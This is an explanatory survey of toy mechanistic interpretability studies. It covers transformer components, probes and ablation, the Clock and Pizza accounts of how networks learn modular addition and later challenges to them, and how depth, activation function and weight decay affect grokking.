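# Which modeling choices in toy interpretability studies change the conclusions, and which results hold in large language models

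## What is a toy interpretability study, and what does its author have to choose?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does by finding its mechanism, the sequence of internal steps that turns an input into an output. Researchers look for this mechanism in the numbers that pass through the network. They most want to explain large language models (LLMs), which are transformers trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. An LLM can have billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, so many researchers start with a toy model, a very small or mathematically simplified network that learns an artificial task such as addition on a clock face (modular addition). A person can hope to analyse a toy model completely.

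A toy study's author has to make many choices that seem to have little to do with the research question, such as how to represent a number as a vector, how many layers to use, and how strongly to shrink the weights towards zero. Some well-known findings changed when another researcher made one of these choices differently. Other findings have held up in networks thousands of times larger.

### The parts of a transformer

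A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The simplest way to give a token to a network is one-hot encoding, which represents it as a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. In a five-token vocabulary, the fourth token is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying this vector by a matrix of weights selects one column of the matrix. That column is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that training can adjust. Every pair of one-hot vectors is equally far apart, so the encoding doesn't place the token for 3 nearer to 4 than to 90, and any such order in the embeddings comes from training.

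After the embedding step, each position in the text carries one vector, the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Writing here means adding. In the notation of a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, one layer performs two additions on the stream h:

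h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final vector is therefore the embedding plus everything that the layers have added along the way, and a researcher can ask of each component what it contributed. (The formulas leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step that researchers can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.)

Attn stands for attention, the only part that moves information from one position to another. An attention layer has several heads. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then computes a score, q·k/√d, for how much position t takes from position s, using the query at t and the key at s, where d is the number of entries in each of those vectors. The softmax function turns the scores for t into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies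 the average by one more matrix and adds the result to the stream at t.

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ maps the stream to a larger number of neurons, the activation function σ acts on each neuron separately, and W₂ maps the result back. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and some theoretical work uses squaring. Without σ, the two matrices would combine into one, and the block could compute only a linear map plus a constant. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

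According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers start a language model's weights at random values, and an algorithm adjusts them with each example so that the correct next word becomes slightly more likely. Because nobody sets the final weights by hand, researchers have to find the mechanism after training has produced it.

### Finding a mechanism

Toy interpretability studies rely heavily on two techniques. One is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a network's activations, the values its components take on a given input. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 blog post, illustrates the idea with three neurons. If their average activations over many texts about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35), that vector defines a candidate "cat direction". The closer a new activation vector points to that direction, the more likely the text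 is about cats. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a component for a given behaviour. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, its average or its value on another input, and measures how the behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues define two scores. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of performance after the ablation to performance before it. Sufficiency is the share of the original performance that remains when the researcher ablates everything except the component. If a network answers 90% of questions correctly, 18% without a certain head and 45% with only that head intact, the head's necessity is 0.8 and its sufficiency is 0.5. Both scores mean little without the same test on randomly chosen components of equal size, which Barez and colleagues also recommend. Quanta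 Magazine reports cases of "self-repair", in which other components took over the function of the part that researchers had switched off. A head can therefore look dispensable even though the intact network relied on it.

When a set of components passes such tests, researchers call the set, together with the connections between its members, a circuit.

### Why start small

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses toy models to study a task that researchers had already studied in pretrained language models. The task is to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the name that occurs only once. The study replaced the sentences with bare symbols, trained networks from scratch on nothing else, and found that one layer with two attention heads and no MLP solves the task perfectly. It suggests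 that circuits in large models may look more complicated because the same components have to serve many other tasks.

In a toy study, the researcher created the data and knows what a correct solution has to compute. There are often few enough inputs to test the model on all of them. Developers seldom train a large language model twice, but a toy model trains in minutes, so the researcher can train it with many seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data) and check whether the same mechanism appears each time.

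Some toy models are simple enough to study with mathematics instead of experiments. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. One of its examples is the deep linear network, a stack of matrices with no activation function between them. For suitable data and starting weights, its training can be solved exactly, and the solution shows that the network learns the strongest pattern in the data first and the weaker ones later. Ordinary nonlinear networks often behave similarly, learning simple functions before complex ones. Another example, the "linearized" network, keeps only the first-order effect of changing the weights. It is also solvable, but its results apply less well to ordinary networks. Its internal representations stay fixed during training, so it cannot learn new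 features, and it often overestimates how much data a real network needs.

The standard objection to toy studies is that some mechanisms appear only at scale. *The Story So Far* says flatly that strategies which worked on artificially simple networks failed on real language models. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) mainly studies how off-the-shelf LLMs handle off-by-one addition, where the examples in the prompt follow a rule such as 1 + 1 = 3. It also reports a small experiment in which small transformers, trained from scratch on an equal mix of normal and off-by-one sums, got about half of each kind right. They had not learned to work out from the prompt which rule applied. This is only weak evidence that size matters, because the experiment was preliminary and a different training setup might have succeeded.

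In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online debate between researchers, one participant pointed out that GPT-2 small, an early and weak language model, achieves most of the far stronger GPT-4's improvement over a network with its components ablated. An explanation could therefore account for 90% of a strong model's performance, measured from that baseline, and still cover only what weak models can also do.

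Defenders of toy models concede that small networks differ from large ones, but they use small networks to learn which principles still hold at larger scale. Someone who fully understands a mechanism in a small network can look for it in a large model, and may find it, a disguised version of it, or nothing. The defence depends on someone doing that check. Simon and colleagues add that knowledge of the building blocks can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole LLM. Their best example concerns the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. In the usual setup, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider, so a rate tuned on a small model is too high for a large one. With a different rule for scaling the starting weights and step sizes, the best rate stays nearly constant, and engineers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This example is about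 training rather than mechanisms, but it suggests that whether a small model predicts a large one can depend on a choice in the setup.

### The choices

Simon and colleagues describe any deep learning system by its architecture, its data, its task and its learning rule. An interpretability study adds the tools of the person who examines the result. In practice the author of a toy study has to settle at least the following:

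- Input encoding: one-hot vectors, embeddings that the network learns, embeddings that the author fixes in advance, or plain numbers.
- Architecture and depth: attention, MLPs or both, and how many layers of them.
- Activation function: ReLU, GELU, squaring, or none.
- Regularization and optimizer: the strength of weight decay, the size of the random starting weights, the update rule and the learning rate.
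- Loss: the quantity that training lowers, such as squared error or the cross-entropy that language models use.
- Data distribution: which inputs occur, how often and in what combinations, and how many the author holds back for testing.
- Analysis: which probe, ablation or statistic the author applies, and at what layer and stage of training.

Some of these look like technicalities and are not. Squaring attracts theorists because it makes exact results possible, but it also gives the network something for free: (a + b)² contains the term 2ab, so a single neuron can multiply two inputs, whereas a ReLU network has to approximate the product with several neurons. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step. With learning rate η, decay strength λ and loss L, the update is

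θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

In the limit of very weak weight decay and very long training, the network first fits the data, and then its weights shrink as far as the fit allows. Many mechanisms may give the right answers, and weight decay favours those that need only small weights.

An experiment from 2019, which Simon and colleagues reproduce, shows that changing one number can change what a researcher finds in a network. A network of 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" network of three neurons, and the experimenter multiplies the larger network's output by a constant α. With α = 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and turn towards the three directions that the teacher uses. With α = 30, the error also falls, but the weights hardly move. A researcher who examined both networks would report that the first had learned the teacher's features and the second had not.

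### What a choice can change

A toy study usually claims that a phenomenon occurs, that a particular mechanism produces it, and that a particular measurement detects it. A modeling choice can undermine one of these claims without affecting the others.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* includes a debate about induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The participants agreed that some heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters do this on repeated strings of random tokens. But simple copying may explain only a small part of what those heads contribute to ordinary text. Two comments suggested that replacing the heads with code that does strict induction would recover perhaps 10 to 20% of the performance lost when the heads' output is held at its average. One participant questioned the measurement,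 because any ablation pushes a model into states that don't occur in normal use, and this might account for part of the shortfall. Another doubted this and suspected that the copying explanation was at fault. So "induction heads exist in LLMs" can be true or false, depending on whether it means that some heads copy in this way on repeated random tokens or that copying explains what they contribute to ordinary text.

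A toy-model result can receive one of four verdicts when compared with LLMs. It is *confirmed in LLMs* if researchers looked for it in a pretrained language model and found the same phenomenon or mechanism. It is *confirmed in altered form* if they found something related but different in an important way, such as a mechanism that works alongside others or holds only for some inputs. It is an *artifact* if it disappears when researchers replace an unrealistic choice in the setup or analysis with a realistic one. Any other result is *untested*, even if it sounds plausible.

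*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five senses in which components of two models can be "the same": they perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. Trott tried this out on attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, following them through nine seeds each of four Pythia models, an open family with published checkpoints from throughout training. The four sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all of them, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in larger models. Their position varied much more, especially between sizes, so a claim about when they appear would have carried over from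 one Pythia model to another, but a claim about their position often would not. Trott measured only where the heads direct their attention, which does not show what function they perform in the model.

Pythia is small by current standards, which is typical of the models studied. Testing a mechanism requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders have only if the developer publishes the weights. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) is at the upper end of the usual size range, transferring interpretability tools across 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Developers can look inside their own systems, but what they publish tends to concern lighter or earlier ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model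 at the time, and the examples in Anthropic's July 2026 study come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September. Results described as "confirmed in LLMs" have therefore seldom been confirmed in the newest frontier models, the most capable of the day. Many recent models also differ in design, replacing each MLP with a set of smaller ones and sending every token through only a few of them. Barez and colleagues note that changing an activation in such a model can also change which later MLPs a token passes through, which makes the effect of the change itself hard to isolate.

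## Does the way numbers are fed in change how a network learns modular addition?

Modular addition is addition that starts again at 0 when it reaches a fixed number n, the modulus. On a clock, n is 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. This is written (10 + 4) mod 12 = 2, where 2 is the remainder when 14 is divided by 12. A network trained on this task receives two numbers a and b from 0 to n − 1 and must give its highest output score, or logit, to c = (a + b) mod n. With n = 59, a popular choice, there are only 59² = 3,481 possible input pairs. The task first attracted interpretability researchers because small networks often grok it, meaning that they generalize long after they have fitted their training data.

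The numbers enter as one-hot vectors. The researcher decides whether each number then gets a trainable embedding, and how the network combines the embeddings of a and b. The network can add the two vectors, concatenate them (so that two vectors of 128 entries become one of 256), or keep them at separate positions and let an attention layer mix them. An influential 2023 paper concluded that the kind of attention largely determines which algorithm the network learns. Later work on the same architectures found the two kinds of attention nearly alike in their first layer, but a clear difference between adding and concatenating.

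### Numbers on a circle

Training usually arranges the numbers on circles. In a suitable pair of directions, the embedding of a is approximately

E_a = (cos θ_a, sin θ_a), with θ_a = 2πfa/n

The whole number f is the frequency. With n = 12 and f = 1, this is the ordinary clock face, with consecutive numbers 30° apart. With f = 5, consecutive numbers are 150° apart, so the order around the circle becomes 0, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on. Most networks use several frequencies at once, each in its own pair of directions.

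*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found circles and calls the circles a robust regularity, but not every network learns them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied a strict test for circularity to their one-layer transformers, and only 34% passed. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the study left mostly unexplained.

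The one-hot encoding helps explain why the frequency varies from one training run to the next. If n is prime, multiplying every number by the same k keeps all the sums correct, because ka + kb = k(a + b). The tokens have no inherent order, so nothing in the training data distinguishes the usual labels from the multiplied ones, or frequency 1 from frequency 17. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, count 12,656 such relabelings for n = 113, including those that also shift the numbers.

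They then tested what this freedom does inside a network by giving a one-layer transformer two separate sets of tokens for the same 113 numbers. Trained on addition alone, the model represented the answers from both sets in nearly the same few directions, but the two sets' vectors for the same answer were unrelated (their average cosine similarity was 0.015, where 1 means an identical direction). When the model also had to learn which of two numbers is larger, which, unlike addition, depends on their usual order, the similarity rose to 0.843.

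### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer uses these circles. In their account the network adds the two angles with the help of the school identities

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b

This gives a point on the circle at the angle of the answer. The logit for each candidate c is cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is largest when c is the correct sum. Zhong and colleagues later named this method the Clock. It requires the network to multiply parts of one embedding by parts of the other. Attention can do that in principle, because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input.

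Zhong and colleagues asked what happens when attention cannot multiply. They replaced the learned attention weights with constant ones, so that the network takes equally from both positions whatever the numbers are. The MLP then receives essentially the sum of the two embeddings:

E_a + E_b = 2 cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) · (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2))

The sum usually lies inside the circle, and its direction shows half the angle of the answer. All pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices, which is why the authors called the algorithm the Pizza. Its logit is the Clock's with an extra factor:

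|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| · cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

Three pairs on a clock face (n = 12, f = 1) show how it works and where it fails.

| a and b | Their angles | Length of the sum | Direction of the sum | Direction doubled | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 90°, 150° | 1.73 | 120° | 240° | 8 (at 240°) |
| 0 and 8 | 0°, 240° | 1 | 300° | 600° − 360° = 240° | 8 (at 240°) |
| 10 and 4 | 300°, 120° | 0 | none | none | 2 (at 60°) |

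The first two sums point in opposite directions, and doubling their angles makes them point the same way. In the last row the two vectors cancel, because the length of their sum is 2|cos(π(a − b)/12)|, which is zero whenever a and b are six apart. The pair 11 and 5 also gives the zero vector, although its answer is 4, so the network cannot distinguish the two cases at this frequency.

Other frequencies can handle pairs such as 10 and 4, which cancel on the original clock face. At f = 2 each step is 60°, so 10 and 4 both sit at 240° and their sum has the full length of 2. Doubling that direction gives 120°, which is the position of both 2 and 8 at f = 2. But the network can also use the opposite of the undoubled direction, 60°, which is the position of 2 on the original clock face. Zhong and colleagues found such "accompanying pizzas", circles at twice the frequency of a main circle that contribute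 with a minus sign.

With a prime modulus, no two embeddings on a circle are exactly opposite, and which pairs are nearly opposite depends on the frequency. For n = 59, the embeddings of two numbers 29 apart add up to a vector of length 0.05 at f = 1 but 0.87 at f = 17. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of one Pizza network to its largest circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three circles.

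"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measurements to classify networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how small changes to the embeddings E_a and E_b affect a logit. If the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two effects are the same. Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. A low value means that the logit varies with a − b, as the Pizza's extra factor implies. The paper's example network with constant attention scored 99% on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, while its example with learned attention scored 33% and 0.85.

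"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports on networks trained with mixtures of constant and learned attention. Networks with little learned attention used the Pizza algorithm and those with more used the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks the boundary moved towards more learned attention, and at a width of 1,024 a network with fully learned attention used the Pizza algorithm. Replacing ReLU with GELU or adding an equals sign to the input changed little.

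### How the neurons double an angle

The Pizza algorithm requires a network to turn half the answer's angle into the whole angle. Zhong and colleagues' evidence that the MLP does this came mostly from checking its outputs. They pointed to the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which ReLU neurons can compute, but the circuits they saw in trained networks were more complicated. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the MLP's many neurons together double the angle.

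Let s = (θ_a + θ_b)/2 be half the angle of the answer. Leaving aside the length of the sum, a neuron's input is cos(s + φ), where the phase φ is particular to that neuron. ReLU keeps only the positive half of this wave. The neuron then contributes to the logit of c with a weight proportional to cos(θ_c + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase. If the neurons' phases cover the circle evenly, their combined contribution approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

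∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(θ_c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − θ_c)

Since 2s is θ_a + θ_b, the right-hand side peaks at the correct answer. Substituting x = s + φ turns the weight into cos(2x + θ_c − 2s), which splits into a cos 2x part and a sin 2x part. The sin 2x part cancels because ReLU(cos x) is symmetric around zero. The cos 2x part leaves the integral of cos x · cos 2x from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3. Without ReLU, the integral would cover the full period and equal zero, so the doubling depends on the nonlinearity.

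Yip and colleagues therefore describe the MLP as doing numerical integration, with each neuron as one rectangle under a curve. In their main network, which had 512 neurons and four important frequencies, the rectangles' total area differed from the true integral by 3 to 5%. They repeated the analysis on networks trained from 151 seeds. In 100 of these networks, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, and in those 100 the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled and evenly spread phases in two-layer ReLU networks that add one-hot vectors. They also proved, for a simplified version of the training, that frequencies compete within each neuron and that the dominant one depends on the random starting weights.

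Yip and colleagues trained only networks with constant attention, which should be Pizzas. But the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their main network's logits, while the Pizza formula explained 86%, so the network looked like a Clock by its logits alone. This happened because most neurons had a small component at double their main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer where the Pizza's own signal is weak.

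### One disc for both kinds of attention

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued that networks with constant and learned attention learn the same algorithm. They compared four architectures at n = 59. Two were Zhong and colleagues' transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention and passed the embeddings to an MLP, one as a sum and the other as a concatenation.

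Their analysis starts from what they call a simple neuron, whose input before ReLU is

cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R)

Here φ_L and φ_R are the phases that a neuron applies to the first and second numbers. The authors group the first-layer neurons by frequency and put each group's inputs for every pair (a, b) into one matrix. If the two phases have the same distribution and vary continuously from neuron to neuron, their theorem gives the rank of this matrix, which is the number of independent quantities that the group receives.

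If every neuron has equal phases, φ_L = φ_R = φ, its input becomes

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ

Every neuron is then a mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of E_a + E_b, so the rank is 2. The possible values of these coordinates fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the neurons need cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b separately, and the rank is 4. The possible values then form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because a and b each move around their own circle. Adding the two circles' coordinates, (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄), projects the torus onto the disc. This loses information, most obviously at the centre, where all pairs of opposite points land.

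The Clock cannot arise at this stage in either case. It requires cos(θ_a + θ_b), which contains products of the coordinates that summing simple neurons' inputs cannot produce. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

The authors checked in several ways whether trained networks fit the theorem. They downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a group of first-layer neurons from each, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, so the supposed Clock contained a disc too. In the concatenating network, capturing that much variance took four dimensions, each with about a quarter of the variance.

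They then recorded which pair (a, b) activates each neuron most in 703 trained networks (the appendix gives 703 for each architecture). A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b. The distribution of these pairs was almost the same for constant and learned attention. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, the distance between these two was about 0.02 to 0.03, while the distance from either one to the concatenating network's distribution was 0.17 to 0.21.

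For deeper networks, they identified the shape of each layer's representations using Betti numbers, which count connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). Across 100 seeds for each depth from one to three layers, the first layer's representations mostly formed a disc in both transformers and the adding network, and a torus in the concatenating network. At the output, all four networks mostly formed a circle, which is the shape of the answers.

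The learning rate was three times as high for learned attention as for constant attention, and the weight decay was 25 times as strong. These settings could have caused or hidden a small difference between the two transformers. The networks from Zhong and colleagues partly guard against this, because that group trained them with its own settings. The comparison between adding and concatenating doesn't have this problem, because those two networks had the same learning rate and weight decay.

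### Adding and concatenating

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues had already compared several networks without attention and reported "radically different behaviors" when the embeddings were concatenated instead of added. The concatenating networks were less often circular and had very high distance irrelevance, but the team left them for future work.

The simple-neuron formula explains the high distance irrelevance. Suppose each neuron contributes to the logit of c with a weight proportional to cos(θ_c + φ_L + φ_R), and the two phases are spread evenly and independently around the circle. Substituting x = θ_a + φ_L and y = θ_b + φ_R in the sum over neurons gives a constant times cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), with the same constant for every a and b. The torus network therefore produces exactly the Clock's logits, without multiplying the embeddings as the Clock does. When the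 two phases are equal, the same calculation gives the Pizza's extra factor |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|.

High distance irrelevance therefore cannot prove that a network is a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the adding network and the concatenating network scored near opposite ends of both older measurements, and that transformers with learned attention were spread widely in between. They infer that the measurements mainly detect whether a neuron's two phases differ.

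The shared embedding table does not seem to be why adding networks form discs. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network that adds embeddings from a separate table for each position. This network could put its two circles in perpendicular planes, so that the sum would keep all the information of the torus, but it behaved much like the network with a single table.

### What is left of the Clock

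Gradient symmetricity still clearly separates the two kinds of attention, though not well enough to classify every network. The distance between the two distributions is 0.775 on the same kind of measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some first-layer neurons in the learned-attention model combine the simple form with a second term that depends on a + b. They interpret this as attention acting as a weak nonlinearity, too weak to turn all the neurons into Clock neurons.

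The same group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, drew a milder conclusion in a conference abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They write that both transformers contain both motifs, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits. This seems to fit the evidence better. The claim that learned attention produces a separate algorithm looks largely like an artifact of the measurements, but the Clock formula still describes well what many of these networks compute by the end.

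Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and researchers still use the terms in much the same way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, still presents Clock and Pizza as two algorithms for the same task. Riemenschneider and Frank describe the Clock as the canonical solution and mention in a footnote that other solutions may emerge. They also cite work that found related circular features in pretrained language models.

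### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a common description for all these networks, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, if n is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, the remainders after division by each factor determine a number modulo n. For example, take 10 + 4 = 14 modulo 12, where 12 = 3 × 4. Dividing 14 by 3 leaves remainder 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing 14 by 4 also leaves remainder 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is therefore 2, the only number in both lists.

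These sets are called cosets, and a prime modulus such as 59 has no useful ones. McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. For n = 59 and f = 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours on the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than twice 59. A neuron at this frequency that responds to answers near 0 on the circle is therefore active for answers such as 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. One such neuron narrows the answer down only roughly, but neurons at other frequencies respond to different sets, and the correct answer is the one that lies in all of them.

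The authors also worked out how many frequencies this takes. They treat the logit of k as a sum of m waves with random frequencies, Σ cos(2πf_i(k − a − b)/n), which equals m at the correct answer. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Five frequencies are enough for n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, and eleven are enough for a modulus a thousand times larger. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n, and trained MLPs and both kinds of transformer showed the same kind of growth. When exact cosets exist, as for n = 66, networks tend to learn the frequencies that match them, but they usually also learn others.

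The description holds best in the first layer, where simple neurons fit well in every architecture. MLPs with up to four layers still answered every test question correctly when the neurons in all layers were replaced with sums of waves that each depend on one input, such as sin(θ_a + φ) + sin(θ_b + φ). The same replacement failed in transformers, where many neurons from the second layer on follow a wave in a + b, as in the Clock, or a mixture of both forms. A one-layer toy model would not show this difference between MLPs and transformers.

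McCracken and colleagues call their account an abstract algorithm, a template that networks can implement in different ways, and they count Clock and Pizza circuits among the possible implementations. This makes the account compatible with nearly everything researchers have found in circular networks, but also less informative. It predicts how many frequencies a network needs, but not whether the first layer will form a disc or a torus.

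Their experiments also showed that the encoding itself affects how many frequencies a network learns. An MLP with one hidden layer that receives one-hot vectors learns about n/2 frequencies, nearly all that exist. In He and colleagues' one-hot network, for example, all 11 available frequencies were used for n = 23. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and earlier studies of networks with trainable embeddings had typically reported three to seven. Depending on whether the network has a trainable embedding, a researcher would therefore conclude that modular addition takes almost every frequency or only a few. McCracken and colleagues can produce either result, but they do not know why the number changes.

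## How do depth, activation function and weight decay change grokking?

A network that groks modular addition can fit its training data long before it generalizes. In a typical run from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers on 1,882 of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers modulo 97. The network fitted those pairs within 1,000 steps, stayed near 20% accuracy on the other pairs for thousands of steps, and passed 99% at step 33,000. Depth, activation function and weight decay can each change this delay several times over, or determine whether the network generalizes at all. They seem to have much less effect on the algorithm it eventually learns.

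### Two solutions and a slow decay

The best-known explanation concerns the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. A network can fit the training pairs by memorizing them or by computing the sum. In the version of the explanation that *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) summarizes, the memorizing circuit forms first, while the generalizing circuit takes longer to learn but needs a smaller norm. Once the network fits its training data, weight decay slowly moves it towards the solution with the smaller norm.

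With learning rate η and decay strength λ, weight decay acting alone would shrink the norm from w₀ to w₁ in about

t = ln(w₀/w₁) / (ηλ)

steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, halving the norm takes about 700 steps. With λ = 0.01 it takes about 70,000. This fits the observation by Nanda and colleagues, who worked out the Clock, that their one-layer transformers did not grok at all without weight decay.

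Some networks grok without weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm increased. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same result. Kumar and colleagues proposed that the network first fits the training data with its internal features almost unchanged and learns useful features only later. They could lengthen or remove the delay before generalization by varying a parameter that controls how much the features change.

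In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first let a two-layer network with modulus 59 train freely. It generalized when its weight norm had fallen to about 55, almost regardless of how much training data it had. They then repeated the training but rescaled all weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The network generalized at every value they tried, so the norm does not need to reach 55, but higher norms delayed generalization. It took 1,492 steps at 85% of the norm from free training, 4,077 at 100%, 13,426 at 115% and 27,925 at 130%. Up to about 125%, each additional 10 percentage points roughly doubled the time. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

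With a learning rate of 0.001, none of the runs at 130% had generalized after 20,000 steps. In an earlier report, the same team concluded from a similar cutoff that a high norm prevents grokking, but such a result shows only that the runs did not grok within the time allowed.

Layer normalization removed most of this control. In a one-layer transformer with normalization, holding any one group of weights above its usual norm at most doubled the time to grok. This is because normalization rescales the activations, which largely cancels the effect of the size of the weights before it. LLMs normally use some form of normalization, so a weight-norm explanation of grokking may not apply to them even if it is correct for simpler networks.

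### Changing depth and activation function

Manir and Rupa varied several choices on the same task. Their networks without attention used one of two settings. Setting A had a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.002 and 256 neurons per layer. Setting B had a learning rate of 0.03, a weight decay of 0.0005 and 512 neurons per layer.

| Hidden layers | Activation | Setting | Seeds that grokked | Mean delay in steps |
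|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GELU | A | 4 of 5 | 72,000 |
| 4 | GELU | A | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8, with residual connections | GELU | A, with changes described below | 3 of 5 | 33,333 |
| 4 | ReLU | A | 2 of 5 | 266,000 |
| 4 | tanh | A | 3 of 5 | 242,667 |
| 4 | GELU | B | 5 of 5 | 45,600 |
| 4 | ReLU | B | 5 of 5 | 196,800 |
| 4 | tanh | B | 2 of 5 | 188,000 |

Manir and Rupa conclude from the first three rows that deeper networks need extra stabilization to grok, but the other rows make this doubtful. The four-layer GELU network grokked with every seed in setting B, so its failure in setting A was not due to depth alone. ReLU and tanh networks of the same depth sometimes grokked in setting A. Manir and Rupa also note, when they discuss activation functions, that the GELU network had not fitted its training data in setting A, so it never reached the stage from which delayed generalization is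 measured.

The eight-layer network was also twice as wide, and it had layer normalization, gradient clipping (a limit on the size of each update) and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Any of these could have helped. A four-layer network with the same additions would have been a fairer comparison.

Which activation function works best also depends on the setting. In setting B, GELU was 4.3 times faster than ReLU, but in setting A it was the only one of the three that never generalized. The settings differ in learning rate, weight decay and width, so the table cannot show which of these made the difference. A separate sweep points to weight decay. With the width and learning rate of setting B, four-layer GELU networks took an average of 220,000 steps to generalize at a weight decay of 0.0001, and 25,333 at 0.001. At 0.002, only twice the best value tested, they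 could no longer fit the training data.

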